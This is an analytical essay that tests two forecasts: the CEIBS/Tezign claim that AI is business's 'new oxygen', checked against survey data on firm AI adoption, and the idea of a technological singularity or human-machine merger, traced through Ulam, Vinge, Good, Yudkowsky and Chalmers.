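# AI as the "new oxygen" of business and the singularity as a merger of people and machines

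## What the two forecasts say and what would count as evidence

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do things people normally need intelligence for, such as understanding a letter or planning a route. People often make two forecasts about it together. The first is that AI will become part of everything a firm does, and that a firm without it will die, as an animal dies without oxygen. The second is that human and machine intelligence will merge in a "singularity", and that the change that follows will be so fast or so strange that past experience no longer helps anyone predict what comes next.

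*AI is the new oxygen*, a white paper by the Shanghai business school CEIBS and the technology company Tezign, describes AI as becoming "as essential to business operations as oxygen is to life". Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, told an audience in October 2026 that "every single company will be an AI company eventually", according to Digital Journal's *AI is coming for every company, Nvidia boss says* (2026). *The Business Case for AI*, from the software seller Oracle, advises firms to plan for AI or risk falling behind their competitors. Nvidia and Oracle both make money if firms believe they need AI. They may still be right, but the evidence has to come from other sources.

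These companies mostly have in mind large language models, programs that can answer questions, write and draw up plans after being trained on huge amounts of text. An AI agent is such a model with access to other software. The user sets a goal, and the agent works out the steps and carries them out. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be a system able to do the full range of human intellectual work. Definitions vary, so two people can agree on everything today's systems do and still disagree about whether AGI exists. Superintelligence would be well beyond AGI. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, defined it as a system at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. Other writers also include a human mind that technology has improved to that level.

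A 2011 interview in ITPro's *Tech Heads*, held at a Cisco conference in Las Vegas, contains early versions of both forecasts. The interviewee, Dave Evans, was then chief futurist at Cisco, which makes networking equipment, and also advised its customers on how networks would affect their businesses. Evans expected the number of devices on the internet to grow from roughly 10 billion to 50 billion within nine years, and ITPro reports that he expected people, livestock, trees and shoes to go online too. This forecast was about networks and hardly involved AI, but it resembles the oxygen claim in predicting that a technology will be in everything.

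Evans also expected people to add electronics to their brains, which would let them send each other thoughts over the network and call up the world's information by thinking about it. He told ITPro that this was "decades out". The early signs he cited were a prosthetic arm and a Toyota wheelchair that users control with their brains. The interviewer then asked whether joining human thought with computers, or "man-machine integration", might be a technological singularity, a change after which people would no longer recognize themselves.

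"It's certainly possible," Evans told ITPro. He reasoned that the size of the skull limits what people can think, so extending that capacity, "physical or virtually", might raise thinking to a new level. But he was unsure that it would happen, and thought it would take longer than other futurists expected because people obstruct their own progress. His example was the ethical and religious dispute over stem cell research. A "reset event" such as a war, a pandemic or an asteroid could also set progress back.

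In that exchange, "singularity" means a change in how human beings see themselves, and nobody mentions machines that outthink people. Cisco's *What future do you see*, a post on the same company's blog, uses the word for the moment when machines reach superhuman intelligence. Neither use is exactly wrong, and the word's meaning has varied for most of its history.

### Where the word comes from

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving as it does elsewhere. The function 1/x equals 10 at x = 0.1 and 1,000 at x = 0.001, but has no value at x = 0. If a quantity grew like 1/(T − t), where t is the present date and T is a fixed future date, it would exceed every finite value before T. A singularity need not involve infinity, though. The absolute value of x is finite at zero, but its graph has a corner there, where the slope is undefined.

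Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and science fiction writer who gave the technological term its present use, meant it in the broader sense. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) explained the term with two analogies. In mathematics, a singularity is a place where some regularity is lost, "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite". In physics, it is a place where the rules change profoundly and what lies beyond is harder to know. So the fact that nothing physical grows to infinity does not refute Vinge.

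Ulam (1958) had already applied the word "singularity" to technology in *John von Neumann*, an obituary of his friend, who worked on the foundations of game theory, quantum mechanics and computing and died in February 1957. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes it brought to human life. He wrote that humanity seemed to be nearing "some essential singularity" in its history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form.

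Writers tend to claim more for that sentence than the text supports. Ulam put the preceding remark in quotation marks, as von Neumann's own words, but not this one, so the text doesn't show which of them brought up the word "singularity". Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, credited it to von Neumann but noted that the subject seemed to be ordinary technical progress, not superhuman minds. EBSCO's reference article *Technological singularity* mistakenly dates von Neumann's use of the term to 1958, the year after he died.

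"Essential singularity" is also a technical term in mathematics. In any neighborhood of such a point, however small, a function comes as close as you like to every possible value. The standard example is e^(1/z) near z = 0, where z is a complex number. A page later, Ulam describes how von Neumann's knowledge of history shaped his forecasts by "a sort of analytic continuation", which in mathematics means extending a function beyond the region where it is known. That method gives no value at an essential singularity. Perhaps the two friends meant that forecasting from the past stops working at some point, or perhaps it was only a good phrase. Ulam adds that most of von Neumann's guesses about the Second World War were right, but that the calamity he thought extremely likely soon afterwards never came.

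### Three meanings, and the merger as a fourth

Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings of the term in the literature. A futurist in AI Magazine (2026) has since mapped seven singularities, including one that occurs when humanity cures death. The most useful division is still the one that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky drew up for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), which has three schools of thought, each with a modest core claim and a strong one.

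Accelerating change is the idea that technology helps to make more technology, so change is faster now than it was 500 years ago, and people who judge the future by their own past will expect too little change. In the strong version, progress follows such smooth curves that a forecaster can predict when a given machine will arrive. The idea's main advocate is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose "law of accelerating returns" is its best-known statement.

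Vinge's idea of an event horizon, a phrase from the physics of black holes, is that the future will differ in kind once something cleverer than humans exists. Humans have been the cleverest beings on the planet throughout their history. In the strong version of the idea, that future is completely unpredictable, just as you could not know where Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would move next unless you played as well as it did. The strong version seems to go too far, because a spectator who cannot guess a single move can still bet sensibly on who will win.

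An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and that its successors would be better still. Yudkowsky compares the strong version to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If each improvement led to an average of only 0.8 more, progress would still feed on itself, but the total would be 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 and so on, which comes to 5, and the process would stop there. At 1.1 the sum has no limit, so the explosion would continue until physical limits or a shortage of something stopped it.

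According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute essay, the three core claims support each other, but their stronger versions tend to contradict each other. Someone who extends today's trend in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of minds smarter than ours, contradicts Vinge, who holds that such predictions are impossible, and Good's followers, who expect the new minds to break the trend by speeding it up.

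Even in the modest versions, acceleration and unpredictability can occur separately. Money in a bank at seven percent interest doubles about every ten years and grows by more each decade than in the one before. That is acceleration of a sort, but anyone can calculate the balance for 2099. An asteroid strike, one of Evans's reset events, would ruin every forecast without any technology accelerating.

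Machines could also overtake people while improving at a constant rate. Sandberg calls this "linear takeover" and models it with a constant human level and a machine level that rises in a straight line, a + bt. Suppose, for illustration, that people score between 90 and 110 on some scale and that a machine starts at 10 and gains 2 points a year. It would reach the lowest human score after 40 years and the highest after 50. People notice differences near their own level far more than differences far below it, so the steady gain over those last ten years would feel like a sudden leap.

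Chalmers distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion. If machines that think as well as human engineers took two years to double the speed of computers, they could then run on the faster computers and make the next doubling in one year, the one after that in six months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, so speed would double infinitely many times within four years, even if the machines became no more intelligent. If each step also brought a small gain in intelligence, both speed and intelligence would pass every finite level by the same date. Chalmers thinks that this would truly deserve the name "singularity", but that the laws of physics would stop it short. He uses the word more loosely, to mean an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described, whether or not anything grows toward infinity.

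Yudkowsky's list does not include the merger of people and machines as a separate meaning of "singularity", though some popular accounts treat it as the singularity itself. The Digital Speaker's *AI’s Grand Plan*, a blog post by a professional speaker, describes Kurzweil's singularity as the moment, due by 2045, when humans merge with AI. The definition from Kurzweil's 2005 book, as it appears in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, instead describes a period of change so rapid "that human life will be irreversibly transformed". For Vinge, superhuman intelligence was what mattered, and the merger was one of four possible routes to it. Yudkowsky includes the merger in the feedback loop, since people with computers attached to their brains would probably use their better minds to design better attachments.

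The merger can happen without any of this. A person who moves a prosthetic arm by thinking has joined brain and machine in a real if modest way, but that doesn't speed up technology in general. Good's machines could also far surpass human intelligence without anyone getting an implant.

### Turning the forecasts into questions

Huang's "eventually" has no date, so it can't be proven wrong, and neither can Evans's "certainly possible." Evans's forecast of 50 billion devices by 2020 was better because it had a number and a year. To test the two big claims, one has to break them into smaller forecasts with similar specifics.

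The first question for the oxygen claim is whether AI really is everywhere. Surveys measure this by the adoption rate, the share of firms or workers who report using AI, which depends heavily on what counts as use. A shop where one employee has a chatbot polish an email may count the same as a bank that runs every loan application through a model. The oxygen claim is about every process in a business, so it would not be established even if every firm had someone using AI.

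Whether firms can survive without AI is a separate question from how many use it. Most offices have a coffee machine, but few would go bankrupt without one. Good evidence would come from comparing firms that use AI with similar firms that never adopted it or lost it for a while. The firms need to be similar because, if rich firms adopt early and tend to survive anyway, a simple count will overstate how much AI helps firms survive. How a firm uses AI may matter as well. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's CEO, warned in July 2026 that a firm without control over the data it shares with outside AI models "will not remain a firm", because it has outsourced its thinking. Landymore (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Warns That Companies Embracing AI Could Drive Themselves Out of Business*, pointed out that Microsoft sells the hosting for the alternative Nadella recommends. Still, if Nadella is even partly right,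 some firms could fail because of how they adopted AI, which the oxygen comparison doesn't account for.

The remaining question is whether AI raises output, usually in the form of productivity, meaning output per hour worked. AI could be necessary to firms without raising the economy's output, since a firm might need it only because its rivals have it, as firms sometimes need advertising.

For the singularity, the central question is whether AI progress speeds up further AI progress, and by how much. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* splits this feedback loop into three: AI that improves AI software, AI that improves chip technology, and AI that produces more chips. The software loop has the shortest delays, since each round takes only as long as training a new model. Chip production has the longest, because it requires building factories. A weak software loop would not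 rule out accelerating progress, since software and chip technology together might still be enough to sustain it.

Whether progress is accelerating is a separate question. Sandberg discusses the growth equation X′ = gX^φ, where X is the stock of knowledge, X′ is the speed at which it grows, g is a constant, and φ (phi) is how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. If φ is between 0 and 1, knowledge grows by more each year, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling. If φ is exactly 1, the percentage rate is constant, which is exponential growth. If φ is above 1, the percentage rate rises and growth is explosive, meaning that the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. A claim of acceleration therefore needs to specify what is growing and whether its yearly gain or its percentage rate is rising. Sandberg also noticed that economists usually seem to choose equations that rule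 out the explosive case from the start. Models built on such equations cannot count as evidence against an explosion.

Vinge described what failure would look like. The most that software can achieve may grow only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Each tenfold gain in hardware would then add the same fixed amount, so decades of exponential improvement in chips would produce only linear improvement in what they can do. The symptoms he gave were large software projects that fail and demand for hardware that falls behind Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. There might be no intelligence explosion in such a world, but on Sandberg's linear model machines could still surpass us later.

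The last question is whether minds and machines are joining. For implants, we can measure how many people have them and how much information passes through them. Evidence is harder to define when the computer stays outside the head, a case that Evans's "virtually" allows. One reasonable test is to compare the person and the AI working together with each working alone. The joining adds something if the pair does better than either, but if the AI does better by itself, the person is only making the results worse and "merger" would be the wrong word.

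## The white paper that called AI "the new oxygen"

CEIBS and Tezign released *AI is the new oxygen* on March 21, 2025, at a conference in Shanghai. Tezign counted more than 700 corporate decision-makers in the audience. The Chinese government and the European Union founded CEIBS in 1994. Tezign sells software that helps large companies make, store and distribute marketing content with generative AI.

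Tezign played a large part in the paper. Its founder and chief executive, Fan Ling, was an executive editor alongside Wang Qi, a professor of marketing at CEIBS. The contributors listed at the back also include Tezign's chief strategy officer, communications manager and marketing events manager. A donation from Tezign set up the research fund behind the work.

The paper describes six companies that did well with AI, and at least two of them worked with Tezign. L'Oréal built its Chinese content platform with Tezign, whose home page, *DAM + GenAI*, displays a testimonial from a L'Oréal marketing head. An unnamed Chinese furniture brand also used Tezign for content production. CEIBS mentions no role for Tezign at the appliance maker Midea, the dairy company Yili, the image library Shutterstock or an unnamed global retailer, though Yili's head of digital spoke at the launch. The cases may all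 be accurate, but they are success stories that a vendor helped to publish, and none is about a company that tried AI and gave up.

### The Cambrian argument

The argument starts with the history of oxygen on Earth. For more than three billion years, nearly all life was single-celled, while photosynthesis slowly added oxygen to the air and sea. CEIBS and Tezign write that once oxygen crossed a "15% threshold", organisms could get far more energy from their food. In the Cambrian explosion that followed, most of the major animal groups appeared within a fairly short time (28 of today's 34, by the paper's count).

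In the analogy, large language models are a similar threshold for business. Each older AI program did one job, such as translation, and people first had to label large numbers of examples for it. The new models can work across many subjects, which makes new kinds of company possible. The analogy also includes a warning that firms will have to keep adapting if they want to last, since an estimated 99% of the new Cambrian species quickly vanished.

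Some of the details are wrong. CEIBS and Tezign compress 3.8 billion years of life into one day and place the Cambrian explosion between 9:35 and 9:42 p.m. An hour on that clock is about 158 million years, so 9:35 p.m. is roughly 380 million years ago, when there were already forests. The Cambrian began about 540 million years ago, which is 8:35 p.m. The 99% looks like the usual estimate of how many of all the species that have ever lived are now extinct, and those died out over the whole history of life.

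These slips do little harm to the argument. A more important problem is that geologists still dispute whether oxygen triggered the explosion. Large, active animals need plenty of oxygen, but small early ones could probably live on much less than there is today. Other possible triggers include the first predators and changes in the genes that control how bodies develop. If oxygen was only a precondition, it explains why the explosion could not have come much earlier, but not why it came when it did. Similarly, cheap language models might make new kinds of company possible without causing any to appear.

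The analogy also doesn't support the idea that firms will die without AI. The Cambrian species that vanished had the same oxygen as the ones that survived, so something else must have killed them. CEIBS and Tezign offer a survey of executives' expectations on this point, but it concerns competitive disadvantage, which is much less serious than going out of business. Among companies with revenue above $20 billion, 71% thought that adapting too slowly to generative AI could put them at a competitive disadvantage, compared with 56% of companies below $5 billion.

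### The matrix and the L'Oréal case

The practical part of the paper is a three-by-three grid. The columns show what a company wants from AI: lower costs and higher productivity, growth in sales, or a new business model. The rows show how deeply the company uses AI. A "proof of concept" is a small trial on one problem, with people checking the results. "Scaling" spreads a successful trial across departments. In "organizational transformation", the company rebuilds its work around AI and lets it make some decisions alone. A bank that tries a chatbot on customer complaints to save money would be at the proof-of-concept stage in the cost column, and its managers could use the grid to discuss where to go next. The grid doesn't include predictions of how much a company in any square will earn, so there is little in it to test.

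L'Oréal's Chinese business is one of the paper's examples of the deepest stage. It has more than 10,000 retail locations, and online shopping sites wanted new promotional material every three to seven days. More than 200 designers used to make the product pages and advertisements by hand. Sales staff now upload a spreadsheet of product information to a platform that L'Oréal built with Tezign, and the software produces a version of the material for each shopping site.

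According to CEIBS and Tezign, jobs that took hours or days now take minutes, and an advertising campaign takes 1 to 1.5 months instead of 3 to 4. About 80% of the relevant staff at L'Oréal Paris China use the system. In *Beauty Giant*, a customer story evidently about the same platform, Tezign claims a tenfold gain in efficiency across more than 20 brands. The evidence is that L'Oréal makes advertisements much faster, but the white paper has no figure for extra sales or profit, and no comparison with a similar company that kept its old methods.

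### The evidence against its own optimism

CEIBS and Tezign admit that most companies are nowhere near this stage. They report that only 48% of generative AI projects make it into everyday use, and that getting there from a prototype takes eight months on average. The figures come from a survey by the research firm Gartner (2024) of 644 people at American, German and British organizations in late 2023. But Gartner's 48% covers all AI projects, and CEIBS and Tezign mistakenly apply it to generative AI alone.

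Gartner's *Get AI Ready* contains the other awkward figures. In every year from 2019 to 2024, between 17% and 25% of organizations said they planned to deploy AI within 12 months, yet the number of deployments in production grew by only 2% to 5% a year. The first range is a share of organizations and the second is growth in deployments, so subtracting one from the other would be a mistake. But suppose that 20 firms out of 100 each run one AI system and another 20 plan to start. If they all did, the number of systems would double from 20 to 40, whereas 5% growth would add only one.

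Deployment has since become much more common. Gartner (2026) reported that four in five organizations had deployed AI, up from two in five in 2024, but in a later Gartner survey (2026), only 22% had scaled it across several business units or adopted an "AI-first" approach.

The white paper recommends closing the gap between plans and results partly by investing more. CEIBS and Tezign cite a survey in which companies that spent a larger share of their IT budget on generative AI were happier with the returns. But the causation could easily run the other way. A company whose first trial goes well will be satisfied and will also spend more on the next one, which is roughly the feedback loop the white paper describes.

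### Everyone breathes the same air

Oxygen is free and available almost everywhere animals live, and they die without it. It also gives no animal an advantage over others.

Unlike the oxygen in the air, AI has suppliers, and they charge for it. CEIBS and Tezign themselves report that companies spent $13.8 billion on AI in 2024, six times as much as in 2023. AI providers commonly charge by the token, a fragment of text. Each token costs very little, but Gartner warns in *Why 50% of GenAI Projects Fail* that the cost can make a project fail once thousands of people use the system for hundreds of purposes. Suppliers can also raise their prices or withdraw a model.

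The last property is the most awkward for CEIBS and Tezign, which tell companies to adapt if they want a lasting competitive advantage. If AI is like oxygen, it is unclear where that advantage would come from.

Business writers had this argument about ordinary computers more than twenty years ago. In *IT Doesn't Matter*, a Harvard Business Review article, Carr (2003) disputed the assumption that information technology had gained strategic value as it became more powerful and more common. Carr wrote that what makes a resource strategic is "not ubiquity but scarcity", because a company gets ahead by having or doing something that its rivals can't.

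*The IT Productivity Paradox*, by Dreyfuss, Gadson and colleagues, explains Carr's distinction between proprietary and infrastructural technologies. A company can keep a proprietary technology to itself, as a drug company does with a patent, but an infrastructural one, such as a railway or a power grid, is worth far more when everyone shares it. An early user of an infrastructural technology may get ahead for a while, but then the price falls, competitors buy the same thing and the lead disappears. Carr accepted that such technologies might by then be "more essential than ever to society", but said that they "no longer matter" to a company's strategy.

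Replies came quickly, and Harvard Business Review printed more than a dozen in its June issue, according to McCredie (2003), in *Does IT Matter to Higher Education?*. One hostile response, CIO's *Why IT Really Does Matter*, granted that Carr's facts might be flawless but called the business conclusions "profoundly silly". *Does Nick Carr Matter?*, a review of Carr's follow-up book in strategy+business, judged the book "flawed — but right".

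The reply most relevant to AI is a short book by Smith and Fingar (2003), *IT Doesn't Matter--Business Processes Do*, which argued that information technology was becoming more strategically important. Their title suggests this is because two companies can buy the same computers but run their businesses on them in very different ways, and the better way of working may be hard to copy.

CEIBS and Tezign defend their own promise in much the same way, arguing that advantage comes from redesigning a company's processes around AI rather than just deploying it. An expert they quote in the L'Oréal chapter concedes that "any company can buy the same AI models". This is reasonable, since a firm can need a common tool and also use it unusually well. But it means that the scarce resource is skill in using AI, which "oxygen" describes poorly.

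Shutterstock, another of the six cases, fits Carr's account better than the oxygen metaphor. The company licenses pictures, video and music from more than two million contributors, and when image generators threatened that business, it began selling the archive to AI developers as training data. Revenue from the segment that includes those sales rose from $16 million in 2021 to $175 million in 2024, which was still under a fifth of the company's $940 million total. Shutterstock also built an AI image tool, but Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple paid for its huge collection of properly licensed material, which few others could offer.

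A year later, the same partners had moved closer to Carr's view. Tezign (2026) reported that Wang Qi, speaking at the launch of the next edition in April 2026, said companies were using AI in such similar ways that customer service bots and content generation were almost "standard configurations". Wang asked how long the savings could last once everyone had reached the same level. The new edition, CEIBS's *Navigating AI-Powered Business Transformation* (2026), calls this problem "value dilution". A company that once made one piece of content a day now makes a hundred, but its competitors do the same, and the people who see the content are no more likely to become customers.

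The furniture brand from the first edition shows how this might happen. It planned to run 1,000 coordinated accounts on the social platform Rednote by 2026, none of them under its official name, and fill them with AI-generated posts. That could work well for the first company to try it. But if ten brands do it, shoppers will have 10,000 such accounts to scroll past, and each brand will have to keep paying for its share to stay visible.

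According to the 2026 edition, a company's remaining advantage lies in its private data, its knowledge of the industry and the "judgement framework" it builds around the models. The design it recommends for that framework is Tezign's own product, a system of AI agents. Tezign says in *"AI+Business Evolution Theory" Forum Held in Shanghai* (2026) that it serves more than 180 enterprises and has annual recurring revenue of nearly $100 million. Customers may well put different things into the system, but their rivals can buy the same system. Gartner expects ordinary AI tools to help a company keep up but not to give it a sustainable advantage.

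### Electricity, meters and the "organizational singularity"

CEIBS and Tezign put "AI is the new oxygen" in quotation marks without naming a source. Similar comparisons, usually to electricity, were common long before 2025. Kevin Kelly of Wired magazine wrote in 2014 that AI would bring objects to life much as electricity had. The computer scientist Andrew Ng turned "AI is the new electricity" into a slogan, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, ranked AI above electricity and fire.

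Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, which also sells software, made nearly the same claim nine years before the white paper. In *We're on the cusp of an AI revolution*, a 2016 article for the World Economic Forum, he expected AI to become "like electrical current", invisible and part of almost everything, and wrote that companies that failed to build it into their products would be unable to compete.

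Electricity is a better comparison than oxygen because it has suppliers, bills and blackouts, and people lived without it for a very long time. More recent talk of intelligence as a metered utility makes the commercial side even clearer, because someone has to own the utility and charge for its use. But comparing AI to electricity gives companies no more reason to expect an advantage. Carr used electric power as an example of a technology that every company came to need without any of them being able to use it to get ahead.

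The singularity forecast also has a business version. Peter Diamandis, who co-founded Singularity University and the XPrize, writes of an "organizational singularity", in which AI agents take over much of the work inside companies. 21st Century Tech's *The Word “Singularity” is Now Being Applied to the AI Business Revolution* describes the idea. In its account, middle managers lose their jobs first, as one person supervises 20 agents that each cost $20 a month. A monthly payroll of $20,000 would fall to $400. The article estimates that up to 75 or 80% of the workforce would be displaced.

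The sum leaves out the supervisor's pay. If the $20,000 covers 20 people at $1,000 each, the new bill is $1,400 and the saving is about fourteenfold. Higher wages don't make the figure correct, because with monthly pay of w dollars, the old bill divided by the new one is 20w/(w + 400), which is always below 20. An agent that works all day may also use far more than $20 worth of tokens.

"Singularity" seems the wrong word for this. It requires no superhuman mind or runaway growth, and a payroll forecast in dollars suggests that the future is still predictable. The article also raises the possibility that people who lose their jobs will start small companies with a few employees and many agents. If they do, the older firms may not keep their savings as profit for long, because the new companies can rent the same agents at the same price.

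## How many firms use AI and whether they could do without it

About a quarter of American firms use AI, according to the latest official count. In a 2026 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, the figure was nearly nine in ten. Both figures could be right, because the surveys covered different firms and defined "use" differently.

The official figure comes from the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) describes a sample of about 1.2 million businesses with employees, excluding farms. The Bureau contacts a sixth of them every two weeks, reaching each business once every 12 weeks. Only about 10%, or some 117,000 businesses, responded in the winter of 2025–26.

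Until late 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". A bakery whose owner had a chatbot write its advertisements could truthfully answer no. In November the Bureau changed the phrase to "in any of its business functions", and the measured rate rose from about 10% to 17%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). Firms' use of AI had hardly changed in those few weeks, so the old and new figures don't form a single series. A Census economist who opposed the change told the payment card company Ramp (2026) that it essentially meant starting over.

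A chart of Census data in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows that the rate under the new wording had reached 24.6% by the two weeks ending October 4, 2026, the last result before the wording changed again. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) noted that an executive order had led the Bureau to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence or SI" from October 19. The new question lists a virtual agent for customer service as an example, so a shop with a chatbot on its website counts as a user of super intelligence, although Chalmers meant something different by the word.

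Europe's main survey, which the statistics agency Eurostat coordinates, instead gives firms with at least ten employees a list of eight technologies, such as speech recognition and machine learning. A firm counts as a user if it uses any of them for any business purpose. The survey put the EU rate at 20% in 2025, up from 7.7% in 2021, with Denmark at 42% and Romania at 5.2%, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. *Firm Size and Sector Gaps in Enterprise AI Adoption* (2026) breaks down the German figures by firm size. The OECD (2026), an organization of mostly rich countries, reports almost the same average for its members, also counting only firms with at least ten employees and excluding the financial sector.

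Interviewers for the British government telephoned 3,503 businesses between January and April 2026, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026). Ingham's *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (2026) reports that the share using at least one AI technology had doubled in a year to 32%.

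*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a McKinsey online survey that 1,719 people in 97 countries answered between May 4 and June 8, 2026. It counts an organization as a user if the respondent reports regular use of AI in at least one business function. McKinsey's definition was stricter in 2017, when an organization had to use AI in a core part of its business or at scale. In 2020 an organization only had to have adopted AI in one function.

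| Survey | Date | Overall | By size | Highest sector | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau | Sept.–Oct. 2026 | 24.6% | 40.7% (250+ staff), 23.3% (1–4 staff) | Information, 39.7% (May) | Kent Applied; Willison; U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) |
| Eurostat | 2025 | 20.0% | Germany only: 57.0% (largest firms), 23.1% (10–49 staff) | – | *Firm Size and Sector Gaps in Enterprise AI Adoption* |
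| OECD | 2025 | 20.2% | 52.0% (large), 17.4% (small) | Information and communication technology, 57.3% | OECD |
| UK government | Jan.–Apr. 2026 | 32% | 52% (larger firms) | Information and communication, 61% | Ingham |
| McKinsey | May–June 2026 | 89% | – | – | Tinkoff and colleagues |

The American figures by firm size are averages over six rounds of the survey, so they lag slightly behind the overall rate. Firms with one to four employees use AI a little more than firms with five to nine, and the rate climbs steeply only above 50 employees. In May, finance and insurance was also well above the national rate, at 33.9%, while retail was at about 14%.

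American firms have been fairly good at predicting their own use of AI. The Federal Reserve (2026) found that about 9% planned early in 2025 to use AI within six months, and the actual rate at the end of June was in line with that. Predictions were less accurate in the Gartner surveys, where deployments fell far short of plans, though using a chatbot is a more modest goal than deploying a system.

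### Why the rates are so far apart

Part of the difference comes from whether a survey counts firms or workers, and from which firms it includes. Imagine an economy with 90 firms of 5 people and 10 firms of 500. If 10 of the small firms and 8 of the large ones use AI, then 18% of firms use it. But the small users employ 50 people and the large ones 4,000, so together they employ 4,050 of the economy's 5,450 workers, or about 74%. A researcher who surveyed only the large firms would find that 80% use AI.

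All three figures are correct, but none of them measures the share of workers who use AI. If only one person in each of those 18 firms used AI, that share would be 18 out of 5,450, or about 0.3%.

Real American figures show the same pattern. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. The gap is smaller than in the example because far fewer than 80% of large American firms use AI.

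The survey's wording also affects the results, as the jump in November 2025 showed. To estimate how much the old wording missed, the St. Louis Fed economists looked at European firms, which answer both kinds of question. On average, the share that use AI for any purpose is about five times the share that use it in production. Applying that ratio to the 7% of American firms that used AI in production in early 2025 gives about 34% for any purpose. The Census Bureau's figure under the new wording was 17%.

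The economists suggest that firms remember uses of AI they would otherwise forget when they see the European list of eight technologies. This seems plausible, since someone who manages a warehouse may not think of the scanner's image recognition as AI until it appears on a list. The evidence is weaker for their conclusion that the mismatch between low firm rates and high worker rates was "mostly illusory". By their own calculation, the 10% of firms that used AI in production in October 2025 implied that about 45% used it for any purpose, so the prediction was further off than it first looked. The European ratio may not apply to the United States.

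Survey results also depend on who answers. *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* (OECD, 2026) describes an online survey of more than 2,000 small and medium-sized firms in 12 countries and calls the sample non-representative. In that sample, 61% used at least one AI application, while the OECD's official data show 17% for small firms and 30% for medium-sized ones, according to Inc. Arabia's *OECD report 61 percent of SMEs use AI*. Firm size can't explain the gap, because the sample included no large firms. The researchers found respondents through online platforms, and firms active on those platforms are more likely to use AI.

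Something similar probably accounts for much of McKinsey's 89%, since people who take the time to fill in a long survey about AI tend to work in places that use it. More than a third of the respondents worked for organizations with over $1 billion in revenue, which also pushes the rate up. But size doesn't fully explain the figure, because even among very large American firms in information, professional services and finance, only 50% to 60% reported using AI in the winter of 2025–26. McKinsey's definition doesn't explain it either, since "regular use" is if anything a stricter standard than any use in the last two weeks. A few months of growth and the countries covered may also have raised the figure.

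Payment records don't rely on memory, but they have their own bias. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of all businesses paid for an AI product or service in September 2026. The figure appears to come from Ramp's data, and if so, it covers only Ramp's customers rather than all businesses. It also leaves out firms whose staff use only free chatbots.

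Official surveys are the better guide to the oxygen claim because they aim to represent ordinary firms, though they may still somewhat understate AI use. Workers use AI for their tasks in 23% of American firms, while 18% of firms report using it in a business function. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* notes that workers sometimes use AI for tasks in firms that don't report using it in a business function. For example, a firm may not count an employee who drafts letters with a chatbot without telling anyone.

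### From trying AI to relying on it

Firms that say they use AI may use it very little. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of firms actively used AI. More than two thirds of the executives used it regularly, but average use was 1.5 hours a week, less than 4% of a 40-hour week.

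Few surveys measure whether the same firms use AI at all, use it regularly and use it deeply. The closest is a survey of 1,320 British micro and small businesses in SME Web's *Only a fifth of small businesses regularly use AI*. It found that 21% used AI regularly and 6% had built it into daily work across the business. So for every firm that had built AI into its daily work, two or three others used it regularly without going that far.

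American data allow a rough estimate for firms of all sizes. The Census Bureau's supplementary questions on AI cover 15 business functions, from human resources to research. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of the firms using AI used it in three or fewer of these functions, so at most 43% used it in four or more. Since 18% of all firms use AI, that is at most about 8% of all firms. Even a firm that uses AI in four of the 15 functions is far from using it in every process.

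Whether a firm could do without AI also depends on what it uses AI for. Bonney and colleagues found AI most often in sales and marketing (52% of users), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%), and least often in distribution, production and sourcing. In a furniture factory, AI probably writes the catalogue while people and older machines make the chairs, so a chatbot failure would delay only the catalogue. But for an advertising agency, writing the catalogue is the core business, so a count of functions can't show how close AI is to a firm's core business.

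British firms look similar. The Next Web's *UK businesses have tripled their AI adoption* (2026) reports that administration was the most common use of AI in the government survey, and that the Office for National Statistics found that firms using AI had only 1.6 AI tools on average.

McKinsey's respondents are further along. Among organizations that use AI, 44% were "scaling" it across the enterprise, up from 38% a year earlier, and most of the rest were still running pilots. The share scaling AI was 54% at organizations with at least $1 billion in revenue and about a third at smaller ones. AI agents, which come closer than chatbots to running a process, were much less widespread, with no more than 12% of respondents scaling them in any single business function. So even in the sample most favorable to the oxygen claim, most organizations use AI, but it runs rather little of what they do.

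### Could firms do without it?

Most firms already operate without AI. About three quarters of American firms reported no AI use in the two weeks before the October survey. In Britain, 38% of businesses said that AI was not relevant to them, down from 51% a year earlier. These figures count against the claim that AI is already as necessary as oxygen, but they don't show whether it will become so. The surveys also exclude any firms that closed for lack of AI.

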